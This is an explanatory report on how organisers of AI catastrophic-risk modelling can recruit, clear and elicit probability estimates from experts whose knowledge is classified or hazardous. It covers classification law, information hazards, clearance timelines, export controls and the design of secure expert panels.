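# Recruiting experts with classified or hazardous knowledge for AI catastrophic risk models

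## Why some of the best-informed experts cannot say what they know

A risk model for an AI-enabled catastrophe is a chain or network of steps or variables, called nodes, leading to a harm such as a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid. Each node has a probability or quantity attached. Governments and AI companies can use these models to decide whether to release an AI system, which safeguards to pay for, and how much a new capability adds to an existing danger. Most of the numbers come from expert judgment because the events have happened rarely or not at all. Many of the people best informed to make these judgments work in weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and military cyber units, and the law forbids them to disclose what they have learned there. Others have never held a government secret but know things they consider too dangerous to publish.

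### How a risk model produces a number

Suppose, with invented figures, that five groups a year attempt some kind of attack. A group must acquire a capability (probability 0.2), then escape detection while it prepares (0.5, given that it has the capability), then carry the attack out (0.1, given both earlier steps). Because each probability is conditional on the steps before it, the modeller can multiply them:

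0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01

Five attempted attacks a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, produce an average of 0.05 successful attacks a year. If each success does 2,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 100 units a year. If an AI system doubles the attacker's chance of acquiring the capability to 0.4, the expected harm also doubles, to 200 units a year. Uplift is the increase an AI system causes in the attacker's chance of success or in the harm done.

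Because the model multiplies probabilities, uncertainty about one of them also makes the result uncertain. If published sources show only that the chance of escaping detection is between 0.05 and 0.9, expected harm without AI could be anywhere from 10 to 180 units. That eighteen-fold range is much larger than the doubling due to AI. Someone who knows how the detection works might narrow the chance to between 0.4 and 0.6, which would put expected harm between 80 and 120 units. In this model, one well-informed person's estimate of that probability improves the answer more than another round of AI testing would.

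For common events, modellers can take probabilities from past cases. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, found too little data on harms directly linked to AI to check their models against. They mention biological weapons as an exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. But that limit doesn't show which node in the model has kept the number of attacks low, or whether AI is about to change it. They therefore use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and uncertainty ranges from experts that is common in the nuclear power industry.

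Their method has six steps. First, they combine types of attacker, target and attack into possible scenarios (560 in their cyber example) and keep a few that are plausible and representative. Second, they break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. Third, they estimate a baseline without AI from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews it. Fourth, they select measurable indicators of AI capability, at present mainly benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Fifth, experts judge what value a node would take if an AI system could solve tasks up to a stated difficulty. Each expert estimates alone, the group discusses the answers, each expert revises, and the organisers combine the revised figures. Sixth, a computer repeatedly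 draws values from the experts' uncertainty ranges and runs them through the network to produce a distribution for the total risk.

The fifth step can take up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, from people who understand both AI and the field of harm. A small experiment in the same paper suggests how much this step depends on their knowledge. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting rationale, and the expert objected to all three false ones. The experiment tested only one reviewer in one field, and the expert presumably noticed the false figures because they had a good idea of the real ones. A reviewer without access to the secret evidence behind a node would have much less to go on.

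Secrecy can also leave whole routes to harm out of a model. If two independent routes lead to the same harm, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂), with another factor in the product for each further route. Murray and colleagues include only the routes they have drawn, and explicitly set the term for any others to zero. With one known route at 1 per cent, their model gives 1 per cent. If a second route at 3 per cent exists, and only people with clearances know of it, the true figure is almost 4 per cent, and studying the first route more carefully would not reveal the error.

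### Classification as a legal bar

Two restrictions keep informed people silent, and they call for different remedies. The first is classification, which governments impose. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials may classify information only if the government owns it, produced or commissioned it, or controls it. The information must also fall into a listed category, and an authorised official must be able to describe how disclosure would damage national security. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage.

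A leak does not declassify information, so a cleared expert may have to stay silent about a fact that everyone else on a panel has read in a newspaper. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals a further connection that meets the test for damage to national security. A risk model is such a compilation, so one built for a government could be classified even if every input were public. Officials and contractors who disclose classified information face sanctions ranging from a reprimand to the loss of their access. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) describes the criminal laws that also apply.

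A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level, but it does not give access to everything at that level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Classified information* explains that the holder must also have a need to know. The Obama administration's order defines this as an official determination that the person requires specific information for a lawful and authorised governmental function. A weapons designer may therefore know a great deal about one node and nothing of what an intelligence agency has learned about the attackers. The knowledge that a single chain requires can be spread among several cleared people who are not permitted to share it with each other. A researcher whose project serves no governmental function does not meet the need-to-know requirement, even with a clearance.

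### Information that is secret from its creation

Nuclear weapons information falls under older and stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except for information the government has since removed from the category. Documents in the category also carry one of the three ordinary classification levels, up to Top Secret, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018). Unlike many other classified documents, they never become public automatically after a set time.

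Ordinary information is open until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment anyone creates it. Zhang and Henderson describe two cases in *AI “Born Secret”?*. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Three years later the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had put together from interviews and public material. Government lawyers conceded that the science was in the public domain, but argued that the danger came from presenting certain concepts together for the first time. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

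Zhang and Henderson think that the same reasoning could reach the output of an AI model. Presumably, it could also reach a risk modeller who has no clearance and simply reasons well about a nuclear node. However, the criminal penalties require an intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that the information will be used to do so, and the *Progressive* ruling does not bind other courts. The US Code of Federal Regulations also requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to determine personally, in writing, whether information that a private person produced without a government contract is Restricted Data. The rule is therefore less automatic in practice than its nickname suggests, but this may not reassure a modeller, who cannot know in advance what the Secretary would decide.

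### Information hazards

Outside the nuclear field, a good deal of dangerous knowledge has never been classified. A privately funded biologist's unpublished result may not belong to any government, and the Obama administration's order forbids officials to classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. The biologist withholds the result because of what might happen if it spread. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a "risk that arises from the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information", where the information may do harm or enable someone to do it. The definition doesn't mention law, clearances or ownership, so it can apply to a graduate student's knowledge as well as a general's.

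Bostrom distinguishes several forms of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible is enough to create one. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility, even one already in print. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, so anything that shortens the search helps them.

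Risk models are especially prone to attention hazards. Murray and colleagues say a benefit of their method is that it can reveal the critical bottlenecks on a path to harm, where defenders should concentrate, but the same information would be useful to an attacker. Withholding information can also help an adversary, who, as Bostrom observes, may infer from an attempt at concealment that the hidden idea is valuable. An expert who talks freely about nine nodes of a model but declines to discuss the tenth may therefore reveal that the tenth is important.

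The two restrictions also differ in who can settle a dispute. A person with authorised access who thinks information is improperly classified can challenge the classification and appeal to an interagency panel. No such body rules on information hazards in general, and in his paper Bostrom deliberately leaves open how serious the various hazards are and how they weigh against the benefits of openness. Two conscientious virologists can therefore disagree about whether the same fact is safe to share. Giving them both clearances would not resolve the disagreement, though a secure room and a small audience might make the more cautious one willing to talk.

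### Which nodes secrecy affects

The restrictions fall very unevenly along a typical chain.

| Node | Main restriction | What outsiders can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' aims and programmes | Classified intelligence on foreign governments and armed groups | Past attacks, court records |
| Weapons development steps | Classification, including Restricted Data; information hazards, above all in biology | Published science, tests on harmless substitute tasks |
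| Offensive cyber operations | Classified state operations and tools; hazards from unrepaired software flaws | Incident reports, criminal cases |
| Detection and interdiction | Classified intelligence methods and weaknesses in protection | Prosecutions, failures that became public |
| AI test results | Few, unless a developer withholds them | Benchmark scores |
| Economic damage | Few | Incident and loss data |

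Detection is probably the hardest of these for an outsider to estimate. When an agency quietly stops a plot, the public learns of neither the attempt nor the agency's success, so it can't calculate the detection rate. In cyber operations, the difficulty grows with the attacker's sophistication. Murray and colleagues use a scale from the think tank RAND that runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and they cite an analysis of more than 12,000 real incidents of AI-powered attacks. That many incidents can support a decent estimate for ordinary crime, but they are a much weaker guide to what a leading state could do with tools it has not yet used.

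AI companies have already had to turn to people with access to secrets about weapons development. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic had worked since April 2024 with nuclear specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test whether its model Claude 3 Sonnet would give out dangerous nuclear information. The work involved a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. A company without access to weapons secrets cannot reliably tell whether its model's answers contain them.

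Secrecy has little effect on the nodes at the two ends of many models. Benchmarks are cheap to run and widely available, which is partly why Murray and colleagues chose them as indicators, and their cyber models measure harm in dollars, for which incident reports and other public records exist. But to turn a public score into a value for a node, someone has to judge how much an AI system with that score would help at a particular step. That judgment depends on what makes the step difficult, which can be restricted information.

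### The legal risk of gathering new evidence

New experiments may not get around the secrecy. In its discussion of biological and chemical risks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that relevant data is "often classified", particularly data on how state actors use AI. Researchers who study how AI can help with weapons development, or who publish their results, may also unintentionally break national security laws or the international treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. This legal risk is greatest for real-world uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as internet access alone.

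Researchers therefore often test harmless substitutes, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. The results conflict. One recent study found that AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help on substitute tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies, with small and perhaps unrepresentative samples, had found little or no effect. Some evaluators publish their findings in varying detail and others withhold them as too sensitive, so even the AI test results in the table are not always public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it remains unclear whether existing evaluations overstate or understate the risk. Part of the answer depends on how closely a substitute task resembles the real one, and most of the people who could judge that from experience are not allowed to discuss the real task in public.

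## Finding, clearing and engaging the experts

To get such people onto a panel, the organiser has to work out who has the knowledge, find a government agency to sponsor anyone without a clearance, wait for the background investigation, convince the owners of the secrets that the panel needs access to them, and get each expert's employer to agree. A private research institute can't grant clearances or access, so a study that depends on secrets needs a government partner from the start.

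### Identifying who knows what

A sensible way to find experts is to take each node of the risk model and identify organisations that have dealt with that problem in practice. Broad labels such as "weapons expert" are misleading. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, criticise AI safety work for concentrating on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus, although chemical weapons, explosives and non-transmissible biological agents involve different technical steps. A panel of virologists would have little to offer on these other threats.

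Hersman and Nelson also write that AI companies lack classified intelligence about states and armed groups, while governments lack the companies' knowledge of what their models can do and how suspicious users behave. Few people know both AI and a weapons field, as participants in a 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling remarked, so most panels will have to bring different specialists together.

An organiser can infer very little about expertise from a clearance, because so many people have one. The US government's latest published full count appears to be in the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies. On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, 1,384,060 of them at Top Secret. Only 2,949,756 of the total were "in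 access", meaning they had also received a briefing and could see classified material.

Newer figures cover only the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, estimates that about 5.5 million people in the department's data were eligible for access to classified information in early fiscal year 2026, and that 2.2 to 2.4 million of them had access. The data include people who have left but remain eligible, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform. They also exclude four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), where a cyber panel would probably look first for experts.

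The few people who know about a particular node of the risk model are hard for outsiders to identify, since they publish little and their employers don't advertise their work. Organisers therefore rely on nominations from agencies and from experts they have already recruited. People tend to nominate colleagues who think as they do, so it helps to ask more than one agency. Organisers also need to word their requests carefully, because anyone who reads an advertisement for a specialist in one narrow problem can tell which node worries them.

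### Sponsorship and investigation

People cannot apply for a US security clearance themselves. An agency, or a company with a classified contract, must first have work for them that requires access to classified information. The company also needs a facility clearance, which includes a check for foreign ownership or influence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency aims to complete these checks within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90 per cent of cases, and within 30 days in the rest.

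*Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, divides the vetting of an individual into initiation, investigation and adjudication (the decision). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations, but most agencies make the final decision about their own employees. Secret clearances and the Department of Energy's L clearance require the same level of investigation. A deeper investigation is required for Top Secret, the department's Q clearance and Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category for intelligence sources and methods.

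The latest clearance times come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* and from figures DCSA officials gave to industry, which ClearanceJobs reported.

| Average days from start to decision | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide, fastest 90 per cent of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Government-wide projection, April to June 2026 | 82 | 146 |
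| Government-wide target | 40 | 75 |
| Defence contractors, all cases | 197 | 243 |
| Contractors: initiation | 21 | 20 |
| Contractors: investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Contractors: adjudication | 117 | 126 |

The contractor figures look much worse partly because they include the slowest tenth of cases. They are the better guide for someone planning a panel, since a candidate with foreign relatives or a career spent abroad may well fall into that tenth. GAO found that 86 per cent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, and that much of what the government told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated the waiting time.

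Clearing a contractor at Top Secret takes about eight months on average, far longer than the elicitation, and by then the AI system under study may have a successor. The Performance Accountability Council reports that about 80 per cent of workers can start work based on preliminary checks, but that doesn't by itself give them access to classified evidence.

People who already have a clearance are much quicker to recruit. Within the Department of War, a new organisation can accept a currently vetted worker in about two days. Some transfers stall, however. The government now monitors clearance holders continuously, and industry representatives told DCSA that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new programme. An organiser in a hurry will still take people cleared for some other purpose, and relatively few of them are likely to be AI researchers.

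### The British levels

The UK has a more centralised system. UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2020) lists five main levels: Accreditation Check, Counter Terrorist Check, Level 1B, Security Check and Developed Vetting. A Security Check allows regular access to Secret material and Developed Vetting to Top Secret, so these two correspond roughly to the American clearances. The job board SecurityClearedJobs also lists enhanced versions of both in *National security vetting UK*.

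UK Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, vets people for all departments. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) reports that it aimed to finish 85 per cent of Security Checks and Counter Terrorist Checks within 25 days, and 85 per cent of Developed Vetting cases within 95. In its worst months of 2022, it finished 15 per cent of the checks and 7 per cent of the Developed Vetting cases on time. In April 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the service was meeting its targets, but declined to give detailed times on security grounds, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). Organisers in Britain therefore have to plan around the targets, whereas those in the United States can use an actual average.

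### Need to know and the employer's consent

A cleared expert must still establish a need to know for each node, and the agency that controls the evidence has little reason to agree unless the panel's work also serves the agency's purposes. Compartmented intelligence requires a separate nomination. At a March 2026 meeting of an advisory committee on industrial security (National Archives, 2026), an industry representative complained that inefficiencies in this process had gone unresolved for more than a year. The committee also heard that universities and small firms can do classified work more cheaply by using a service provider's systems instead of building their own secure facility.

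Employers can also refuse to let an expert take part. US ethics rules generally bar federal employees from accepting outside payment for speaking or writing about their official duties, so they usually take part as an assigned task or unpaid in a personal capacity. Laboratories and contractors have to account for their employees' hours. An AI company may worry that its employee will reveal what an unreleased model can do. A written agreement that the employer will not see individual answers helps, because experts may give the official position instead of their own if they know their manager will read the estimate.

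### Where the experts come from

Serving officials have the most recent intelligence on attackers and on how well detection works. In cyber operations, the NSA holds much of this knowledge. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for dangerous abilities and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The government has also asked AI companies to pause some cryptography research, and the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knew. An NSA expert who estimated a cyber node would therefore be judging a danger their own agency had already acted on. Officials can also have a stake in their agency's budget or its reputation for stopping plots.

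Staff of the national laboratories know why particular steps in weapons development are hard. Their knowledge of physics and engineering ages slowly, but their beliefs about what AI can do may be out of date within months. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, has nearly 121,000 cleared employees under continuous evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a government push for the laboratories to collaborate with leading AI companies, so their staff may end up assessing a partner's product.

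Most of those laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, a legal class that also includes centers run by RAND and MITRE, which mainly study defence and security problems for a sponsoring agency. US procurement rules give centers in this class unusual access to government and company data. In return, they must be independent and free of organisational conflicts of interest. Their analysts often see the work of several agencies, though they are usually not directly involved in operations, and their information may date from their last project. The centers still depend on their sponsors for money, and may need their approval to work for anyone else.

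Ordinary contractors build and run many of the relevant systems, so their knowledge can be very current but also very narrow. In 2019 they accounted for 497,271 of the people eligible for Top Secret access, more than a third of the total. A firm that sells defences gains from a high estimate of the threat, while a firm that built the existing defences may prefer a low one.

Retired practitioners have more time, and often more freedom to disagree with their old agency. Their knowledge of current programmes stops at about the date they left, which matters a great deal for detection methods but much less for the practical difficulty of a laboratory procedure. Some now advise companies with an interest in the answer. Many remain eligible for access to classified information for a while after leaving, and are among the more than three million people in the Department of War's data who are eligible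 but do not currently have access. The Obama administration's order also allows agencies to waive the need-to-know requirement for historical researchers and some former presidential appointees.

AI company staff know the most about unreleased models, but their employers have the most obvious commercial stake in a risk model's results. OpenAI's job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that obtains clearances, briefings and government approvals for employees. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that the company cites its cleared staff, who work alongside government personnel, as a safeguard in its contract for classified AI work. A cleared employee might worry that the company could lose both a model release and a government customer if the results are unfavourable.

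A government can also share what it knows without clearing a company's staff. Anthropic reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration tested its Claude models for a year, then gave the company a curated set of indicators for telling worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. These indicators can help build a safeguard, but they would be less useful to a risk modeller, who also needs to know how much the worrying conversations would help an attacker.

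### What former officials may say

Retired experts are still bound by Standard Form 312, the nondisclosure agreement that everyone signs to get access to US classified information. Its obligations last for life unless the government releases the person in writing. Signatories who are unsure whether something is classified must ask before they disclose it. People who have had access to compartmented intelligence sign a further agreement to submit relevant writing for government review before they show it to anyone unauthorised. The CIA asks its former employees to submit nearly anything they write about intelligence.

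The courts have strongly backed prepublication review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without review, even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge to the review system from five former officials.

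In an unclassified study, a former official can discuss published sources, criticise the method, explain in general terms how institutions work, and give opinions that have passed any required review. They can't confirm or deny a classified fact, even a leaked one. The Department of Energy has a "no comment" policy for this situation, because a correction from someone who knows the truth would reveal which published claims are accurate.

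Probabilities are harder to handle than written answers. Suppose public evidence suggests a probability of 0.5 for some node in the model, and a former official says 0.05. Even without an explanation, readers could infer from the number that the official knows of an obstacle the public doesn't. The official could withdraw the estimate if reviewers object, or give 0.5 based on the public evidence. But giving 0.5 would leave readers unaware that the study contains a figure the official doesn't believe.

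Organisers can reduce the problem by sending the questions to the reviewing agency well before the session, to leave time for a reply. They can ask for written reasons that rest only on published sources. They can also decide in advance which nodes all former officials will skip, so that one person's refusal doesn't single out a node.

### A survey of 111 national security professionals

A confidential survey is the least demanding way to recruit experts with classified or hazardous knowledge. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, asked 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical specialists 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It published only aggregate results and a few unattributed quotations. Nearly a quarter of respondents had served in government for at least 20 years. About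 47 per cent had worked for the defence department, 21 per cent for the intelligence agencies and 13 per cent for the Department of Energy or its laboratories, with some people counted more than once.

Forty per cent of respondents thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed 10 million or more people by 2050. Thirty-three per cent said that AI already adds meaningfully to the risk of biological weapons development, and another 37 per cent expected it to do so within two to three years. These figures show that serious concern is common among people with long government careers. But a modeller can't use them in a chain of conditional probabilities, because no question was about the probability of a particular step given the steps before it. The respondents also disagreed about whether AI's skill at design creates much danger while later, practical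 steps remain difficult. Classified evidence might bear on that dispute, but nobody could cite it in an unclassified survey.

The sample probably leans towards people who already cared about the subject, since 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, partnered with and supported the institute. Both facts make it hard to treat the answers as the view of the national security profession as a whole, though neither invalidates them. The survey also reached few people from the places where weapons knowledge is concentrated, about 14 of 111 (13 per cent).

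### Vetting people outside the clearance system

There is no general clearance for people whose dangerous knowledge is unclassified. An official one might not help, because it would test their loyalty to a state and be a poor measure of their judgement about what to publish. US law does require an FBI security risk assessment for people who handle certain dangerous biological materials, but not for people who only know how to misuse them.

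An organiser has to build a substitute for government clearance from references, checks and contracts. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* sets out a graduated scheme for AI companies. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and of government watch lists. Those who run weapons-related or cyber evaluations would be reviewed for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their officials. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face scrutiny based on the government's clearance criteria, including financial vulnerability. A panel's organiser could likewise vet each member according to how much of the risk model they would see.

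Private vetting has weaknesses. Under Californian law, an employer that commissions certain background reports must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and let them request a copy, which is a problem if the report concerns suspected links to a foreign intelligence service. Just Security suggests that the government could do the sensitive checks and give the company only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum already lists help with personnel vetting among the support agencies may offer AI companies. Confidentiality agreements are a still weaker safeguard, because breaking one normally leads to a civil lawsuit long after the information has spread.

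The NSA is considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and whether to demand a first look at significant code-breaking findings, according to a Reuters report relayed in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. It is unclear whether the proposals will become formal rules or who would enforce them. If they do become rules, a researcher who can now join a risk modeller's open panel could need government permission to do so.

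### Nationality limits

Only US citizens can hold an ordinary US clearance. Agencies may give a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access to information classified up to Secret, but not to Restricted Data. These limits restrict the choice of AI experts for a panel more than the choice of weapons experts. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, though some will have become citizens.

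Export controls can also apply to unclassified panels. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items, are stricter. Lawfare warns that they could apply to an informal discussion with a foreign national about how a model might help someone weaponise a biological agent. Permanent residents count as "US persons" under both sets of rules, so they may be able to join an export-controlled discussion but not a classified one.

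Licences can solve some of these problems. The dual-use rules have exceptions for nationals of partner countries but no comparable one for Chinese nationals, and the military rules set a policy of denying licences for them. Just Security therefore expects companies to keep some staff out of certain weapons evaluations. The rules can also change suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

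The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and appoint independent experts to help, but it can't oblige the United States to share secrets that would help interpret the results. The US and Europe exchange classified information only under agreements between governments, and nuclear weapons information needs a special one. Britain has had one since 1958, but the Commission has none. Unless each country runs its own panel, a multinational panel will probably be limited to information that its most restricted member is allowed to see.

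### Private panels that produce restricted information

A private panel that discusses a nuclear node could accidentally create Restricted Data under the "born secret" rule that Zhang and Henderson describe. The safest course is to ask about outcomes, such as the chance that a group completes a step in two years, and not how it would do so. If a nuclear node needs technical discussion, the organisers can consult the Department of Energy's classification office beforehand. If the panel still produces something worrying, its members should stop circulating it and contact that office, without attaching the material to an ordinary email.

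Export law is a more likely source of trouble because it can apply to information that isn't secret. Both sets of regulations generally exempt published information, which protects a panel that discusses existing papers. The exemption may not cover the panel's own unpublished synthesis or an answer from an AI model. Just Security argues that frontier models can probably already generate controlled technical information. The government can impose civil penalties without proving that anyone meant to break the rules. A private panel with foreign members should therefore take legal advice before it meets, record its questions to any AI system and the answers, and limit the most technical sessions to US persons.

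## How a cleared panel produces estimates

A cleared panel is a group of experts with security clearances who use classified evidence to give judgments in a secure facility. It can follow the same procedure as an open panel, but secrecy rules limit what each member may read, hear and write down. Murray and colleagues take their rounds of estimating, discussing and revising from the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* calls for a diverse group, anonymous estimates in both rounds, and feedback to the members before a facilitator leads the discussion.

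Hemming et al. (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol with 76 people of varying expertise, randomly divided into eight groups. Working remotely, the participants estimated the outcomes of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers later compared the estimates with what had happened. They report that the protocol improved the participants' judgments. A cleared panel usually has far fewer members, who can't work from home, and it may never learn the true answers. The reef study is a reason to try the protocol in a secure facility, but it is weak evidence that the protocol works equally well there.

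### The evidence packet

Murray and colleagues give their experts as much background evidence as they can. On a cleared panel, the agencies that own the evidence decide what the experts see, and they may remove details about a source to protect it. The experts then can't judge how reliable a claim is. For example, three reports that a group has acquired some capability are much weaker evidence if they all repeat one informant than if they come from unconnected sources. An organiser can ask the agency to grade each source and mark which reports depend on each other, without identifying anyone.

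It also helps to ask for the first estimate twice, once from public evidence alone and again after members have read the classified part of the packet. If the median at a node moves from 0.5 to 0.2, the organiser knows that the classified evidence matters there. If the median barely moves at any node, an open panel might have done as well.

Each IDEA question asks for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Murray and colleagues want these answers at about five levels of AI capability. A model with 20 nodes would therefore need 400 numbers from each expert per round, or 800 over both rounds. At two minutes a number, that is almost 27 hours. Murray and colleagues let their experts answer over a long period, partly to prevent fatigue. But members of a cleared panel have to answer questions about classified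 nodes inside the facility, often on a short visit, so the organiser has to drop some questions. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues don't ask about uplift at steps with a better than 85 per cent chance of success without AI, and the organiser could use the same rule.

Many organisers begin with calibration questions, to which they already know the answers. An expert who gives ten ranges with 90 per cent confidence in each should capture about nine of the answers, and someone who captures five is overconfident. Organisers can show the experts their scores as feedback, or give more weight to those who do best. For a cleared panel, the most relevant questions would come from old secret assessments whose answers an agency later learned. But some members may remember the answers, and the agency has to approve access to each question. Public questions are much easier to obtain, though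 skill at judging election results or commodity prices may not carry over to weapons programmes.

### Discussion and anonymity

A member of a cleared panel may have to tell colleagues that their figure is much too high without being able to say why. If the others defer, the second round of estimates mostly repeats one person's opinion. If they ignore the remark, the panel loses the evidence it was set up to use. The organiser can reduce the problem by asking the agency that owns the information beforehand for a summary that everyone may hear, or by holding a separate session for those with further access.

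The facilitator needs access to everything that members may discuss, as do the skilled forecasters whom Murray and colleagues bring in to question experts about their reasoning. Few such forecasters are likely to have the right clearances, so it would be easier to have them coach the panel on unclassified practice questions and stay out of the classified session.

Anonymous estimates discourage members from following the most senior person present. On a panel of six, however, everyone may be able to tell who gave an unusual number, especially if only one member has worked on the relevant programme. Classified networks also log what users do, so security staff may be able to trace an answer. A facilitator can collect estimates on paper under code numbers and show the panel only the median and the range. Seating managers and their subordinates on separate panels is also sensible.

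### Records and software

An estimate and the written reasons for it normally take on the classification of the evidence behind them. Members leave their notes in the facility and may lose access to them if they change jobs. The facilitator's record therefore has to be detailed enough for a different panel to update the model. For each estimate, it should give the exact wording of the question, the version of the packet, the range, the reasons and the AI system the expert had in mind.

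Every program needs approval before it can run on a classified network, which is a reason to use simple tools. They are enough for the final calculation, which repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges. Organisers can write and test the software outside the classified network with invented numbers, then submit the finished version for approval while the experts' clearances are being processed.

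### Members cleared for different compartments

Compartments divide secret information by subject, so two people with Top Secret clearances may not be able to see each other's evidence. This separation can bias the panel's estimate even when every expert is right about their own node.

Take an invented case in which an attacker is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled attacker has a 0.4 chance of acquiring a capability and a 0.8 chance of escaping detection. For an unskilled attacker, the chances are 0.1 and 0.2. An intelligence analyst correctly puts the average chance of acquiring the capability at 0.25. A detection specialist in another compartment correctly puts the average chance of escape at 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.125, but the true probability of both is

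0.5 × (0.4 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.17

The organiser's figure is about a quarter too low. Most attackers who acquire the capability are skilled, so their chance of escape is 0.68. The specialist didn't know enough about these attackers to point this out.

Murray and colleagues preserve such links by drawing a full set of values from one expert at a time. An expert who thinks attackers are skilled will tend to give high values at several nodes, and the simulation keeps those values together. When no panel member has access to every node, nobody can supply a full set, so the organiser must combine different people's answers. If the software then treats their uncertainties as unrelated, it repeats the error in the example.

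The analyst can partly solve this problem by describing two types of attacker in general terms and estimating how likely each is. The specialist then estimates the chance of escape for both types, without learning which one the intelligence suggests is more likely. At least one person with access to both compartments should check that the two experts mean the same thing by "skilled". The alternative is to brief every panel member into every compartment, but the owners of the secrets may well refuse.

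### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) met many of these problems when it completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. A presidential directive required regular assessments to guide biodefence spending, and the department hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, an Ohio research contractor, to do the work. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) write in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the report was originally classified Secret, but that the government declassified portions for publication in an outside review. Parnell chaired the review committee, which the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, set up at the department's request.

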